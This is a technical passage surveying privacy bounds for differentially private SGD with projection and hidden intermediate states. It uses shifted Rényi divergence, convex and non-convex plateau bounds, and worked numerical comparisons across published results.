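Shrinking the domain's diameter D reduces the diameter noise in proportion and also lowers the convex error bounds above, all of which contain D. This helps only while the domain still contains weights with low loss. If the minimum of an m-strongly convex loss lies a distance r outside the domain, every permitted model has a loss at least mr²/2 above the minimum.

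The domain must also be large relative to the noise. In the example with a million weights, the noise added at each step under the composition bound has length 2.2 and is almost perpendicular to the current weights. If the weights lie on the surface of a ball of radius 5, the noise increases their length to about 5.5, and projecting them back onto the ball shrinks them by 9%. If this happens at every step, projection acts as a strong, unintended regulariser.

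Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, prove an error bound for DP-SGD with projection. They assume that the expected loss on new data is L-smooth and m-strongly convex, that its minimum lies strictly inside the domain, and that the gradients of individual records have a variance of at most v² around their mean. The step size can be at most 9/(20L). Let Δ be the gap between the expected loss and its minimum. At some step of the run, the average of √Δ is then at most of the order of

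√L · D²/(ηCT) + D/√(ηT) + B + v√(η/b) + √L · dσ²/(ηC) + σ√(d/η).

The first two terms measure unfinished optimisation and fall as T grows. B is the bias from clipping, and running more steps doesn't remove it. The term with v comes from sampling batches, and the last two come from the privacy noise.

Liang and colleagues point out that a smaller D can improve both privacy and accuracy. It shortens the distance that training has to cover, and if σ comes from a bound proportional to D², it also reduces the noise. The argument holds as long as the domain contains the minimum, but the trainer doesn't know where the minimum is, and using the private records to find it would leak information.

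The bound is also uninformative when the noise comes from the diameter. Substituting σ = D√(α/(2ε)) into the last term and squaring gives αdD²/(2εη), which the limit on the step size makes at least 1.1αdLD²/ε. But smoothness alone keeps Δ below LD²/2 everywhere in the domain. If we take the theorem's unstated constant as 1, the noise term exceeds the worst possible error unless ε is more than about 2.2αd. A smaller D lowers both values by the same factor, so it doesn't make the bound useful. If composition gives the smaller σ, the noise no longer depends on D, so a smaller D reduces only the two optimisation terms. Also, the error bound holds at some unidentified step, while the privacy guarantee covers only the last iterate.

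Liang and colleagues also measured leakage for a network that doesn't meet the convexity assumption. They trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a clipping norm of 20, a step size of 0.1 and D set to 20, 60 or 100. The noise on each coordinate of the gradient was 0.002, which makes σ = 0.0002. For the attack, they trained ten similar "shadow" models to learn how a model's outputs differ between training images and other images. They then estimated ε from the attack's error rates on the real model. The estimate was lower for smaller D and tended to level off as training continued.

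Their theory also predicts levelling off, but at a vastly higher value. The constant part of their privacy bound is at least αD²/(2σ²), which for D = 20 is

α × 400/(2 × 0.00000004) = 5,000,000,000α.

For D = 100, the constant bound is 125 billion α. In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues define the domain as all weights of length at most D. Its diameter is therefore 2D, so the constant bounds should be four times as large. Even without this correction, the constant bound for D = 20 would become smaller than the composition bound only after 25 million steps, or 250,000 passes through the data, because their formula for composition adds about 200α per step with batches of 100.

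The measured plateau therefore can't confirm the value of the bound. An attack scored on 10,000 training images and 10,000 others can't produce an estimate above about 9.2 unless one of its error rates is zero. The published charts show normalised theoretical curves, so readers can compare shapes but not sizes. Liang and colleagues describe the attack as a lower bound that shows trends, not an exact measure of leakage.

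The experiment provides some evidence that projection limits what this attack can find, since the estimated ε rose with the number of passes in the runs without projection. This may have little to do with the theorem, because a model confined to a small ball may fit its training images less closely, which gives the attack less to detect. Projection may also gradually erase the influence of early steps by shrinking the weights. A direct test of the bound would need enough noise to make the bound small. For D = 20 and a loss of 1 at order 10, the noise on every weight would need a standard deviation of about 45, in a domain where no weight can be larger than 20.

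## Convex losses: bounds smaller than both

For a convex loss, composition and the diameter bound both overestimate the privacy loss of the last iterate. Composition counts the influence of every step in full, even though noise added in later steps partly hides it. The diameter bound allows one record to move the weights across the whole domain, but in a single full-batch step it can move them by at most s. A proof that uses both the later noise and the per-step limit gives a bound that stops rising, usually far below the diameter bound.

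The proof uses the earlier result that a gradient step on identical data never moves two runs farther apart. That result requires a smooth convex loss, a step size of at most 2/L and gradients with norm at most C. Altschuler and Talwar point out that generalised linear models such as logistic regression don't need the bound on gradient norm, because their clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss.

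### How later noise hides an earlier shift

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, asked what happens to a difference between two runs once both go back to using the same data. Suppose the replaced record moves the weights by up to h in one step, and the run ends k − 1 steps later without using that record again. The attacker sees only the final weights, which contain the noise of k steps. The proof lets each step's noise hide a distance of h/k. Each of these costs α(h/k)²/(2σ²), and together they cost

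αh²/(2kσ²),

which is 1/k of the loss when a single step's noise has to hide the whole shift.

If the gradients in between were zero, this would follow at once, since the k noise terms add up to a Gaussian with variance kσ². The difficulty is that real gradient steps bend the distribution of the weights into shapes that nobody can write down. Feldman and colleagues get around this with the *shifted Rényi divergence*. For distributions P and Q and a distance z ≥ 0, it is

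R_α^(z)(P‖Q) = the smallest value of R_α(P′‖Q),

where P′ is any distribution obtained from P by moving every outcome by at most z. *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution* (2022) describes it as a Rényi divergence smoothed out by optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another. At z = 0 it is the ordinary divergence. If every outcome of P lies within z of every outcome of Q, it is zero, because P can be moved onto Q completely.

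Two lemmas track this quantity through a training step. The contraction lemma covers the gradient step. Let φ and φ′ be the steps on X and X′, neither of which increases distances, and suppose they send any given point to places at most s apart. Then

R_α^(z+s)(φ(w)‖φ′(w′)) ≤ R_α^(z)(w‖w′).

The step does not lengthen a move of length z, and switching from φ to φ′ adds at most s to its length.

The shift-reduction lemma covers the noise. If G is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then for any a ≥ 0

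R_α^(z)(P + G‖Q + G) ≤ R_α^(z+a)(P‖Q) + αa²/(2σ²).

So noise can reduce the shift by a, but the divergence bound then grows by the amount needed to hide a displacement of a. To prove this for z = 0, let w be drawn from P, and let v be a displacement of length at most a such that w + v has distribution P′. The noisy output w + G equals (w + v) + (G − v). By post-processing, an attacker who sees these two terms separately learns at least as much as one who sees only their sum. The first term contributes R_α(P′‖Q). The second is Gaussian noise displaced by at most a, so it contributes at most αa²/(2σ²). The composition lemma lets us add the two contributions.

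Feldman and colleagues apply the lemmas to every step in turn. If the replaced record can shift step t by sₜ, the last iterate has a loss of at most

(α/2) · Σ aₜ²/σ²,

for any amounts aₜ whose running total never exceeds that of the shifts and equals it at the end. The noise of a step can therefore hide earlier shifts but not later ones.

The benefit is clearest in a single pass through the data with one record per step. In that case, n − t + 1 noise terms hide the record used at step t. In the five-record example, the loss is 0.08α for the last record and only 0.016α for the first. The weights must stay hidden until the end, but the order of the records doesn't have to be random or secret, which matters when phones contribute in turn over a network that others can watch.

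This does not reduce the last record's privacy loss, so the guarantee for the person with the greatest loss stays the same. A trainer can fix this by ending the run on m public records, which divides the last private record's loss by m + 1. The trainer can also stop at a random step. If the noise is large enough, every record's loss is then at most 2 ln(n)/n times the loss of a single unprotected use.

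With full batches, every step adds a new shift, and all of that step's noise is needed to mask it, so the bound is again the composition total. The bound grows because the argument starts at step 0, where the two runs have the same weights, and therefore includes every shift since then, even when the shifts add up to far more than the domain's diameter.

### Starting the proof R steps before the end

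Altschuler and Talwar trace the two runs back only to step T − R. Both runs are inside the domain at that point, so they are at most D apart. The proof uses nothing else about the first T − R steps, so it doesn't matter how many there were. This leaves only R steps to analyze, run on adjacent datasets from starting points up to D apart.

To bound its loss, they write the noise of each step as the sum of two independent Gaussians with variances σ₁² and σ₂², where σ₁² + σ₂² = σ². The σ₂ part hides the replaced record. Composition over R steps puts the cost at Rαs²/(2σ₂²). Once the proof has paid for that difference, both runs apply the same gradient steps, and the σ₁ part only has to hide the initial distance D. By the result of Feldman and colleagues, R steps do this at a cost of αD²/(2Rσ₁²). The total is

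(α/2) · (Rs²/σ₂² + D²/(Rσ₁²)).

The best split makes σ₂² and σ₁² proportional to s√R and D/√R. The total then becomes

(α/(2σ²)) · (s√R + D/√R)².

Expanding the square gives s²R + 2sD + D²/R. A longer stretch increases the composition cost and makes the initial distance cheaper to hide, and the two costs balance at R = D/s. That is also the smallest number of steps in which one record could drive two runs from the same point to opposite ends of the domain. At this R the privacy loss is

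2αsD/σ²,

and it stays there however long training lasts. This plateau is four times the geometric mean of the one-step loss αs²/(2σ²) and the diameter bound αD²/(2σ²).

With full batches, the two lemmas give the same formula without splitting the noise, if the noise in each of the last R steps hides a distance of s + D/R. Random batches need the split because the replaced record shifts a step only if the batch contains it. The privacy loss from the σ₂ part becomes R times that of the sampled Gaussian mechanism. Altschuler and Talwar prove that the resulting bound has the same order as the full-batch bound if the noise multiplier exceeds about 11 and α is not too high. Their numerical formula does not have these restrictions. For batches in a fixed order, the bound has an extra term that depends on the batch size, because the last batch may contain the replaced record and no later noise can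 hide it.

### When the plateau helps

This is the full-batch bound for the five-record example, where s = 0.08 and D = σ = 1, at several values of R.

| Final steps R | Distance to hide per step, s + D/R | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.583α |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.196α |
| 13 | 0.157 | 0.160α |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.250α |
| 157 | 0.086 | 0.586α |

The first row, with R = 1, is the earlier diameter bound for DP-SGD's last step with a convex loss. Since R = 1 is always allowed, the best R never gives a larger bound. The bound is smallest at R = 12.5, and 12 or 13 steps give almost exactly 0.16α. (An appendix by Altschuler and Talwar uses D + s where their proposition allows D, which would raise this to 0.173α.) Composition reaches 0.16α after 4D/s = 50 steps, so the new bound is smaller from step 51 on. After 1,000 steps, it is a twentieth of the composition bound and less than a third of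 the 0.5α for a separate release. With Mironov's conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵, the new bound gives an ε of 2.9, and the first row gives 5.8.

For a run of realistic size the plateau is much less useful. The earlier run with 50,000 records had s = 0.00002, D = 10 and σ = 0.0005. If its loss were convex and every step used the full batch, the plateau would be

2α × 0.00002 × 10 / 0.00000025 = 1,600α.

The bound of 1,600α is 125,000 times smaller than the diameter bound of 200 million α, but it still converts to an ε of about 1,900. It also doesn't help for the planned 2,500 steps, where composition gives 2α. Here D/s is 500,000 steps, and composition exceeds 1,600α only after two million. Random batches of 1,000 make the bound larger, because the noise is already small relative to one record's gradient and the proof has to divide it further. At order 2, the numerical formula gives a plateau of about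 21,000, compared with 3,200 for full batches.

A developer with a fixed target can turn the plateau into a noise level. A loss of ε at order α requires

σ = √(2αsD/ε).

For the earlier target, a loss of 1 at order 10, this is 0.063 for a run of any length. Composition requires 0.0022 for 2,500 steps and 0.022 for 250,000, and the diameter bound requires 22.4.

The extra steps don't improve the guaranteed accuracy, however. With this σ, the noise term dσ²/(2η) in the earlier error bound for convex losses becomes 2αdCD/(nε), whatever the step size. This term is 4 for a model with 1,000 weights trained on 50,000 records, whereas composition with well-chosen settings had a lower limit of 0.028. Altschuler and Talwar defend long runs on practical grounds. They argue that typical problems are easier than the worst case, and that models often keep improving long after the stopping point derived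 from worst-case theory.

More data lowers the plateau in proportion to 1/n. The composition total falls faster, like 1/n², and the diameter bound doesn't fall at all. Smaller steps raise the plateau if the noise shrinks with them, as it does in most implementations. With full batches and a noise multiplier z, so that σ = zηC/n, the plateau is

4αnD/(z²ηC),

and halving η doubles it. For the same reason, the bound doesn't level off if the step size decays during training. Altschuler and Talwar show that with step sizes falling like 1/√t it grows like √T, which is still slower than composition's growth in proportion to T.

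### Two random walks in an interval

Altschuler and Talwar also prove that, for some convex losses, the privacy leakage scales with the parameters in the same way as their upper bound. Their example is the earlier linear-loss example with its single weight confined to an interval of length D. Every record in X has zero loss, so only noise moves the weight, in a symmetric random walk. X′ replaces one record with another whose linear loss always pushes the weight to the right, by s/2 per step on average.

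The attacker checks whether the final weight is in the right half of the interval. On X, the probability that it is there is ½ by symmetry. On X′, the exact distribution is intractable because projection moves the walk back whenever it hits an end, so Altschuler and Talwar compare it with a simpler walk that is never farther to the right. They place this walk at the left end 1.5D/s steps before training ends and ignore projection at that end. The record then pushes the walk right by 0.75D on average, to a point D/4 beyond the middle. If the accumulated noise is small compared with D/4, the final weight is in the right half almost every time.

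The theorem therefore needs conditions on D and σ. The diameter must be at least 1,000 times ηC, the longest possible gradient step, and the noise accumulated over 1.5D/s steps must have a standard deviation of at most about 3% of D. Altschuler and Talwar call such assumptions mild, and they didn't try to optimise the constants. But the condition on the noise means that σ² ≤ sD/1500, which makes the plateau at least 3,000α. The proof therefore covers only runs for which the upper bound is too large to be useful. The proven lower bound is also about 50 million times smaller than the upper one. Both bounds depend on n, D, η, C and σ in the same way, but they are too far apart to show how large the leakage actually is.

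A rough calculation narrows the gap. Suppose the same single weight is trained with full batches, and the replaced record pushes it right on X and left on X′. After a long run, the weight's distribution falls off exponentially from the end towards which the record pushes, over a typical distance of σ²/s. With the parameters of the realistic run, this distance is 0.0125, in an interval of length 10. The two runs therefore finish at opposite ends of the interval, and anyone who sees the final weight can tell which dataset produced it. At order 2, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions is about sD/σ² = 800, a quarter of the bound's 3,200. So even a better proof could not give a useful guarantee at this noise level without assuming more about the loss.

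In the five-record example, σ²/s is 12.5, more than twelve times the length of the domain. The noise scatters the weight over the whole domain at every step and erases most of the record's earlier effect. The lower bound doesn't apply to this example, and the true loss may be far below 0.16α.

### Strongly convex losses

A loss that is m-strongly convex, for example because of a regulariser, adds a pull that brings the two runs together. For η < 2/L, a step on identical data multiplies the distance between them by at most

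c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηL|),

which is less than 1. In the contraction lemma, a shift of z then becomes cz + s instead of z + s. Old shifts shrink before the noise has to hide them, so the proof can go all the way back to step 0 without the total growing for ever.

The amounts aₜ must now satisfy Σ c^(T−t) aₜ = s · Σ c^(T−t). The sum of their squares is smallest when aₜ is proportional to c^(T−t), so that the latest steps do most of the hiding. The resulting bound is

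(αs²/(2σ²)) · (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T).

This bound never exceeds the composition total for (1 + c)/(1 − c) steps, which is about 2/(ηm) when c = 1 − ηm and ηm is small. It doesn't depend on the domain's diameter, so the trainer doesn't need a bounded domain.

With c = 0.9 the limit is 19 steps, as in the earlier example of linear losses with a regulariser that shrinks the weights by 10% per step. The numbers match because examples of that simple kind attain the bound. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* proves this, and so the formula is exact for the whole class of losses considered here when η ≤ 2/(L + m). Previously, an exact privacy analysis for more than one step existed only for quadratic losses, where every iterate is Gaussian.

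Adding a regulariser with m = 0.2 to the realistic run gives c = 0.9, provided that L is at most 3.8. The privacy loss then levels off at 0.015α, compared with 1,600α when the loss function is only convex. It reaches 78% of that level after 20 steps and 99% after 50. To meet the target of 1 at order 10, each step needs noise of 0.0002, about an eleventh of what composition requires for 2,500 steps. This saving was not achievable in the comparison with output perturbation, and it holds for every loss function that meets the conditions.

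Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, had reached a convergent bound for this case a year before Altschuler and Talwar, by a different route. They replaced each discrete step with a continuous diffusion and followed the privacy loss through time. The replaced record adds to the loss at a limited rate. The noise removes some of it, and removes more the larger the loss already is, so the two effects eventually balance. For full batches, with σ converted to the noise on the weights, their bound is

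(αs²/(2σ²)) · (4/(ηm)) · (1 − e^(−ηmT/2)).

This bound levels off at about twice the exact value. In their example, with 5,000 records, η = 0.02 and m = 1, the plateau equals the composition total for 200 steps, while the exact formula gives 99 steps. They tested the bound on squared-distance losses, for which they could calculate the leakage directly, and it was never more than four times the actual leakage. Their theorem assumes that training starts from a suitable random point.

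The result also helps with accuracy, unlike the plateau for merely convex losses. Chourasia and colleagues show that noisy gradient descent reaches an error of order d/(n²ε²), the best possible for strongly convex losses up to factors that depend on δ and the loss. Their algorithm needs on the order of n log n gradient evaluations, compared with n² for the algorithm of Bassily and colleagues.

### Small batches

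Extending these results to small batches is harder because a record then has a large effect on a few steps and none on the others. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, showed that the obvious extension, which treats the batch as the entire dataset, is useless because its bound plateaus far above the one composition gives.

In their own analysis, the privacy loss increases by the usual composition amount at each step whose batch contains the replaced record. At every other step, the loss decreases because the gradient step and its noise act as random post-processing on shared data. For shuffled batches, they then average over the record's possible positions in a pass. The resulting bound grows with the number of passes but converges exponentially fast.

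Ye and Shokri compare their bound with composition in a small example with 50 records, batches of two, C = 2, η = 0.02, m = 1 and noise of 0.4 on the weights. At order 10, the composition bound grows by about 0.002 per pass, while theirs levels off at about 0.0155. Their bound is smaller from the eighth pass, although the theorem guarantees an improvement only after 1/(ηm) + n/b passes, which is 75 here. After 200 passes, the composition bound has reached 0.4. A second bound, for batches drawn afresh at each step, also converges but is higher. Ye and Shokri attribute this to a weak treatment of sampling. For a single step, earlier work proves a reduction by a factor of (b/n)², while theirs proves only b/n.

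They also explain how to meet the conditions in practice, with logistic regression as the example. A regulariser supplies the strong convexity, and a cap on the length of each record's feature vector limits L. The trainer then clips only the gradient of the original loss, because clipping the regulariser's gradient with it could weaken the strong convexity that makes the bound converge.

The same kind of argument works for zeroth-order methods, which estimate the slope of the loss by evaluating it at nearby points, usually along a few random directions. Under standard composition, using more directions per step does not improve privacy. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves a convergent privacy bound for the last iterate. For strongly convex losses, the bound levels off at a value inversely proportional to the number of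 directions, so extra directions improve both the estimate and the privacy guarantee.

### Bounds without Rényi divergence

All these proofs except the exact one bound a Rényi divergence, and converting that bound to (ε, δ) loses some precision. The shifted divergence doesn't carry over directly to more exact descriptions of privacy, because it depends on properties that only divergences have. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* replaces the shifted divergence with a hypothetical third run.

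The third run starts at step T − R with the same weights as the run on X′. At each later step it takes a weighted average of the two runs' updates, and the weight on the update from X rises until the third run coincides with the run on X at the last step. The distance between these two runs at each step corresponds to the shift in the older proof. Comparing the third run with the run on X′ involves only Gaussian noise and small displacements, so the proof can use the exact trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives.

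For convex losses on a bounded domain with full batches, the outcome is the guarantee of two Gaussians whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, with

μ² = (3sD + s²⌈D/s⌉)/σ² ≈ 4sD/σ².

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Expressed as a Rényi bound, this is the same plateau as before, so the gain comes entirely from skipping the conversion from Rényi to (ε, δ). In the five-record example, μ is 0.57, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the exact formula gives an ε of 2.3, compared with 2.9 from Mironov's conversion. The gain is larger for strongly convex losses because the exact result also halves the earlier Rényi bounds, so a trainer can meet the same target with half the noise variance.

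The paper tests the method on regularised logistic regression trained on the MNIST digits. Training goes through the batches in a fixed order, and δ is 10⁻⁵. The three accounting methods apply to the same trained models.

| Passes | ε, composition | ε, best Rényi bound | ε, shifted interpolation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 90.9% |
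| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement over composition comes from keeping the earlier weights hidden, which both of the other methods rely on. Avoiding Rényi divergence then reduces ε by about another quarter. The comparison is unfavorable to composition, though, because the batches come in a fixed order and random sampling therefore can't reduce its bound. A trainer who drew Poisson batches could prove a much smaller ε by composition alone. The convergent bounds are still rising at 200 passes, so this run ends before they plateau. Going from 50 to 200 passes raises test accuracy by 1.25 percentage points and ε by 3.2.

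## Non-convex losses: what can still be proved

Without convexity, a gradient step on identical data can move two runs farther apart, so the proofs for convex losses no longer apply. Suppose the two runs have weights on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss. Each run steps downhill, and the distance between them grows. For a smooth loss with constant L, one step on the same data multiplies that distance by at most

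c = 1 + ηL,

and a ridge that curves downwards as steeply as L allows attains this factor. Clipping doesn't raise this factor. But any distance that the noise of one step leaves unhidden can be c times as large after the next gradient step. Spreading the work over many steps, which made the convex bound so small, therefore saves less.

### Hiding a distance that grows

Altschuler and Talwar left open whether the privacy loss still levels off without convexity, as did Ye and Shokri. Chien and Li proved that it does for smooth losses on a bounded domain. Like Altschuler and Talwar, they start the proof R steps before the end, when the two runs are at most D apart, and split each step's noise between the new shift s and the existing distance.

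Number these last steps k = 1, …, R, and let aₖ be the part of the old distance that step k hides. By then the starting distance may have grown by a factor of cᵏ, so hiding aₖ accounts for only aₖ/cᵏ of it. The amounts must satisfy

a₁/c + a₂/c² + … + a_R/c^R = D.

With the best split of the noise, step k adds α(s + aₖ)²/(2σ²) to the bound. The total is smallest when s + aₖ is proportional to 1/cᵏ. This makes aₖ largest in the earliest of the R steps, because any distance left for later steps grows. For strongly convex losses, aₖ was largest in the latest steps.

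Chien and Li state their theorem as an optimisation problem for software to solve, and Liang and colleagues object that this makes it hard to use. For long runs with full batches, though, the problem has an exact solution, apart from rounding R to a whole number. The best R satisfies c^R = 1 + (c − 1)D/s, which is again the number of steps in which one record could drive two runs from the same point to a distance of D. The privacy loss levels off at

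α(c + 1)[(c − 1)D² + 2sD]/(2σ²).

When c = 1, this is the convex plateau, 2αsD/σ².

In the five-record example, L = 1 and η = 0.1, so c = 1.1 and the best R is 8.5. Over nine steps, the noise added in the first step hides a distance of 0.34, and the noise added in the last step hides 0.16. The bound plateaus at 0.273α, compared with 0.16α for a convex loss and 0.5α for the diameter bound. Composition gives a smaller bound for the first 85 steps.

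Chien and Li also track the distance forward from the start of training, when both runs have the same weights. If the runs are at most Dₜ apart after t steps, then after the next step they are at most

min(cDₜ + s, Dₜ + 2ηC, D)

apart. For strongly convex losses, this distance levels off at s/(ηm), which can be far below D, and using it in place of D makes the bound strictly smaller than the earlier Rényi bounds. For non-convex losses with full batches it never helps. After t steps the tracked distance is at least ts (unless it has reached D), and hiding it later costs at least 2ts² in units of α/(2σ²). Composition charges only ts² for the same t steps. The full-batch theorem therefore gives the composition total until that total reaches the plateau. Chien and Li list an improvement over composition in this early phase as an open problem.

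For random batches, they replace the privacy loss from the new shift with that of the sampled Gaussian mechanism. They also cover shuffled batches by averaging over the possible orders, but know of no numerically stable way to compute that average.

### How much curvature the bound tolerates

The plateau always exceeds

α(c² − 1)D²/(2σ²),

so it can't be smaller than the diameter bound αD²/(2σ²) once c² reaches 2. That happens at ηL = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

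With R = 1, the method gives the earlier last-step bound for smooth losses, α(cD + s)²/(2σ²). The best R lowers this bound by α(D − s)²/(2σ²) for every c. In the five-record example, the reduction is 61% of the last-step bound when ηL = 0.1, but only 9% when ηL = 2.

The table gives the plateau for that example and for the realistic run with 50,000 records, assuming full batches.

| ηL | Five-record example | 50,000 records |
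|---|---|---|
| 0 (convex) | 0.16α | 1,600α |
| 0.01 | 0.171α | 4 million α |
| 0.1 | 0.273α | 42 million α |
| 0.41 | 0.687α | 198 million α |
| 2 | 4.32α | 1.6 billion α |
| Diameter bound | 0.5α | 200 million α |

In the larger run, a slight departure from convexity removes almost all of the improvement. The term with D² overtakes the term with s once L exceeds 4C/(nD), which is 0.000008 in this run. In the five-record example, the shift is large enough for the plateau to exceed the diameter bound earlier, at ηL = 0.28. The diameter bound in the last row is for a separate release. The bound for the training run itself is α(D + 2ηC)²/(2σ²), and the plateau for 50,000 records is smaller than this up to ηL = 0.49.

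More data doesn't remove the D² term either. As n grows, s shrinks to zero, but the plateau in the five-record example falls only to 0.105α. Chien and Li criticize Kong and Ribero's bound for not vanishing on large datasets, and the same criticism applies to their own non-convex plateau. For a fixed number of steps, however, Chien and Li's bound falls to zero as n grows, because it never exceeds the composition total, which also falls to zero.

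Neural networks probably exceed the threshold. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when full-batch gradient descent trains a network, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises until η times that curvature is about 2. With ηL = 2, the plateau is more than eight times the diameter bound. Those experiments used neither clipping nor privacy noise, so the curvature under DP-SGD may differ. The theorem also needs an L that holds for every record and everywhere in the domain, which can be much larger than the curvature along one training path. Chien and Li acknowledge that the constants are large for networks, partly because the analysis treats all the weights as one vector. They suggest analysing each layer separately.

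The factor 1 + ηL is also larger than necessary for the kind of curvature that Cohen and colleagues measured. Downward curvature always pushes two runs apart, but upward curvature pulls them together unless the steps are so long that they overshoot. If the curvature lies between −m and L, gradients are never clipped, and ηL is at most 2, then a step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ηm. A network whose loss has strong upward curvature but only weak downward curvature could therefore still be below the threshold if no gradients were clipped.

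### Gradients that change abruptly

Some losses have no finite smoothness constant. The function ¾ · sign(x) · |x|^(4/3) has slope |x|^(1/3), which rises by 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001. That is 100 times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero. Chien and Li therefore extend their proof to gradients that satisfy the weaker *Hölder condition*

‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖^λ

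for some λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary smoothness. The function above satisfies the condition with λ = 1/3 and L = 1.59.

A gradient step can now increase a distance x to as much as x + ηLx^λ. The proof works backwards through the last R steps, so each step requires solving for x given the distance after the step. The solution has a formula when λ = ½ and can be computed numerically for other values. Any noise allocation that meets the constraints gives a valid bound, so an imperfect numerical search can only make the bound larger than necessary.

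A smaller λ may reduce the bound even when the loss is smooth, if it comes with a much smaller L. Chien and Li tested this on a two-layer network with 64 hidden units, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. At each point along the training path, they sampled 100 points within a distance of 1 and recorded the largest ratio of gradient change to distance^λ. They repeated this from 20 random starting points and used the largest value as L in the bound, with the settings of the five-record example. Some values of λ below 1 gave a smaller bound, but very small values made it larger.

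Chien and Li call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim that networks satisfy the condition in general. A sampled maximum is only a lower bound on the true constant. The network has about 500 weights, and in a ball with that many dimensions nearly all uniformly drawn points lie close to the surface, so the test gives little information about short distances, where abrupt changes matter most. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can't satisfy the condition for any λ above zero, because their gradients jump when a unit switches on.

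### What clipping supplies and what it destroys

At λ = 0, the condition requires only that two gradients never differ by more than a constant. Clipping guarantees this, with a constant of 2C. A gradient step then adds at most 2ηC to the distance between the runs, whatever the loss and whichever records the batch contains. Over the last R steps, the noise has to hide a total distance of D + 2ηCR. Dividing it equally costs

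α(D + 2ηCR)²/(2Rσ²),

which is smallest at R = D/(2ηC), where it equals

4αηCD/σ².

This is the convex plateau for a single-record dataset, where s = 2ηC. It requires clipping and projection, but not convexity or smoothness. In the five-record example it is about 0.8α, which is larger than the diameter bound. This agrees with Chien and Li's remark that for λ near 0 their bound merges with the smaller of composition and output perturbation. But Chien and Li's steps are long compared with the domain. When D is more than 8ηC, the plateau from clipping alone is below the diameter bound.

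For the run with 50,000 records, this bound is 80 million α, compared with 242 million α from the last-step bound that holds for any loss function. It is also smaller than Chien and Li's plateau for smooth losses when ηL exceeds 0.18. It is still useless as a guarantee, because a privacy loss of 1 at order 10 would require noise with a standard deviation of 14 on every weight, in a domain of diameter 10.

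The result affects two claims about non-convex losses. Liang and colleagues suggest that non-convex bounds are inherently looser, since theirs grows with D² and the convex one with D, but the bound from clipping grows only with D. Chien and Li conclude that their kind of proof needs some continuity in the gradients, citing a counterexample by Annamalai in which hiding the earlier weights doesn't improve privacy. On a bounded domain, however, clipping is enough to make the bound plateau, although the plateau doesn't fall as the dataset grows.

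Clipping has the opposite effect on convex losses, where it can turn a step that brings two runs together into one that pushes them apart. Take the convex loss ½x² + y for weights (x, y), with η = 1 and C = 1, and start the two runs at (1, 0) and (2, 2), a distance of 2.24 apart. The gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 1), so a step without clipping leaves the runs 2 apart. Clipping shortens the gradients to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.89, 0.45), so the second run moves down less in y than the first, and the distance grows to 2.40.

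Chien and Li therefore assume in their convex results that gradients never exceed C, and conjecture that extra conditions on the loss could replace this assumption. They also propose combining their theorem with Kong and Ribero's result that clipped steps have an expansion factor of at most √2 · κ, where κ is 1 for convex losses and larger otherwise. But Chien and Li's plateau is smaller than the diameter bound, αD²/(2σ²), only when the factor is below √2, so the combination gives a convergent bound that is always above the diameter bound, even for a convex loss.

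### Other convergent bounds

Kong and Ribero separate downward curvature, at most m, from upward curvature, at most L. Their constant is

κ = √(1 + 2ηm[1 + m/(2(L + m))]),

for step sizes up to 1/(2(L + m)). As m approaches zero, κ approaches 1, whereas 1 + ηL stays the same. If m equals L, however, κ is larger than 1 + ηL for every step size the theorem allows. The benefit is therefore limited to losses that are close to convex.

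Their last-step bound, α(κD + 2ηC/b)²/(2σ²), can't fall below the diameter bound, since κ is at least 1. They also prove a bound without a bounded domain for batches in a fixed order. Each extra pass through the data adds

4θα(ηC/(bσ))²,

where θ depends on the expansion factor and on the number of batches per pass. For a convex loss without clipping, θ is 1 divided by the number of batches, so extra passes cost little. With clipping, the expansion factor is at least √2 and θ is more than ½. Each pass then adds more than 2α(ηC/(bσ))², which is the cost under ordinary composition when the replaced record appears in one batch per pass.

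Liang and colleagues give a closed formula for smooth losses with random batches, under add-or-remove adjacency. In terms of σ, and with the best split of the noise, their bound becomes

α((1 + ηL)D + 2ηC/√(nb))²/(2σ²).

With full batches, this is the same as the last-step bound for smooth losses. It converges because the proof goes back only one step, and it always exceeds the diameter bound. For an unbounded domain, the total in their theorem grows in proportion to T.

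*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* makes the weakest assumptions, since it requires clipping and projection but no smoothness or convexity. It follows δ directly instead of a Rényi divergence. Let p be the probability that a batch contains the replaced record, and let θ_ε be the exact δ for two Gaussians whose centres are (D + 2ηC)/σ standard deviations apart. If the batch omits the record, both runs take the same step and the noise multiplies the previous δ by at most θ_ε. If the batch contains it, the proof assumes the worst, that the runs were fully distinguishable before the noise. Together these give

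δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − p)θ_ε δₜ + pθ_ε,

which converges exponentially fast to pθ_ε/(1 − (1 − p)θ_ε). The result holds for Poisson batches and for fixed-size batches drawn without replacement.

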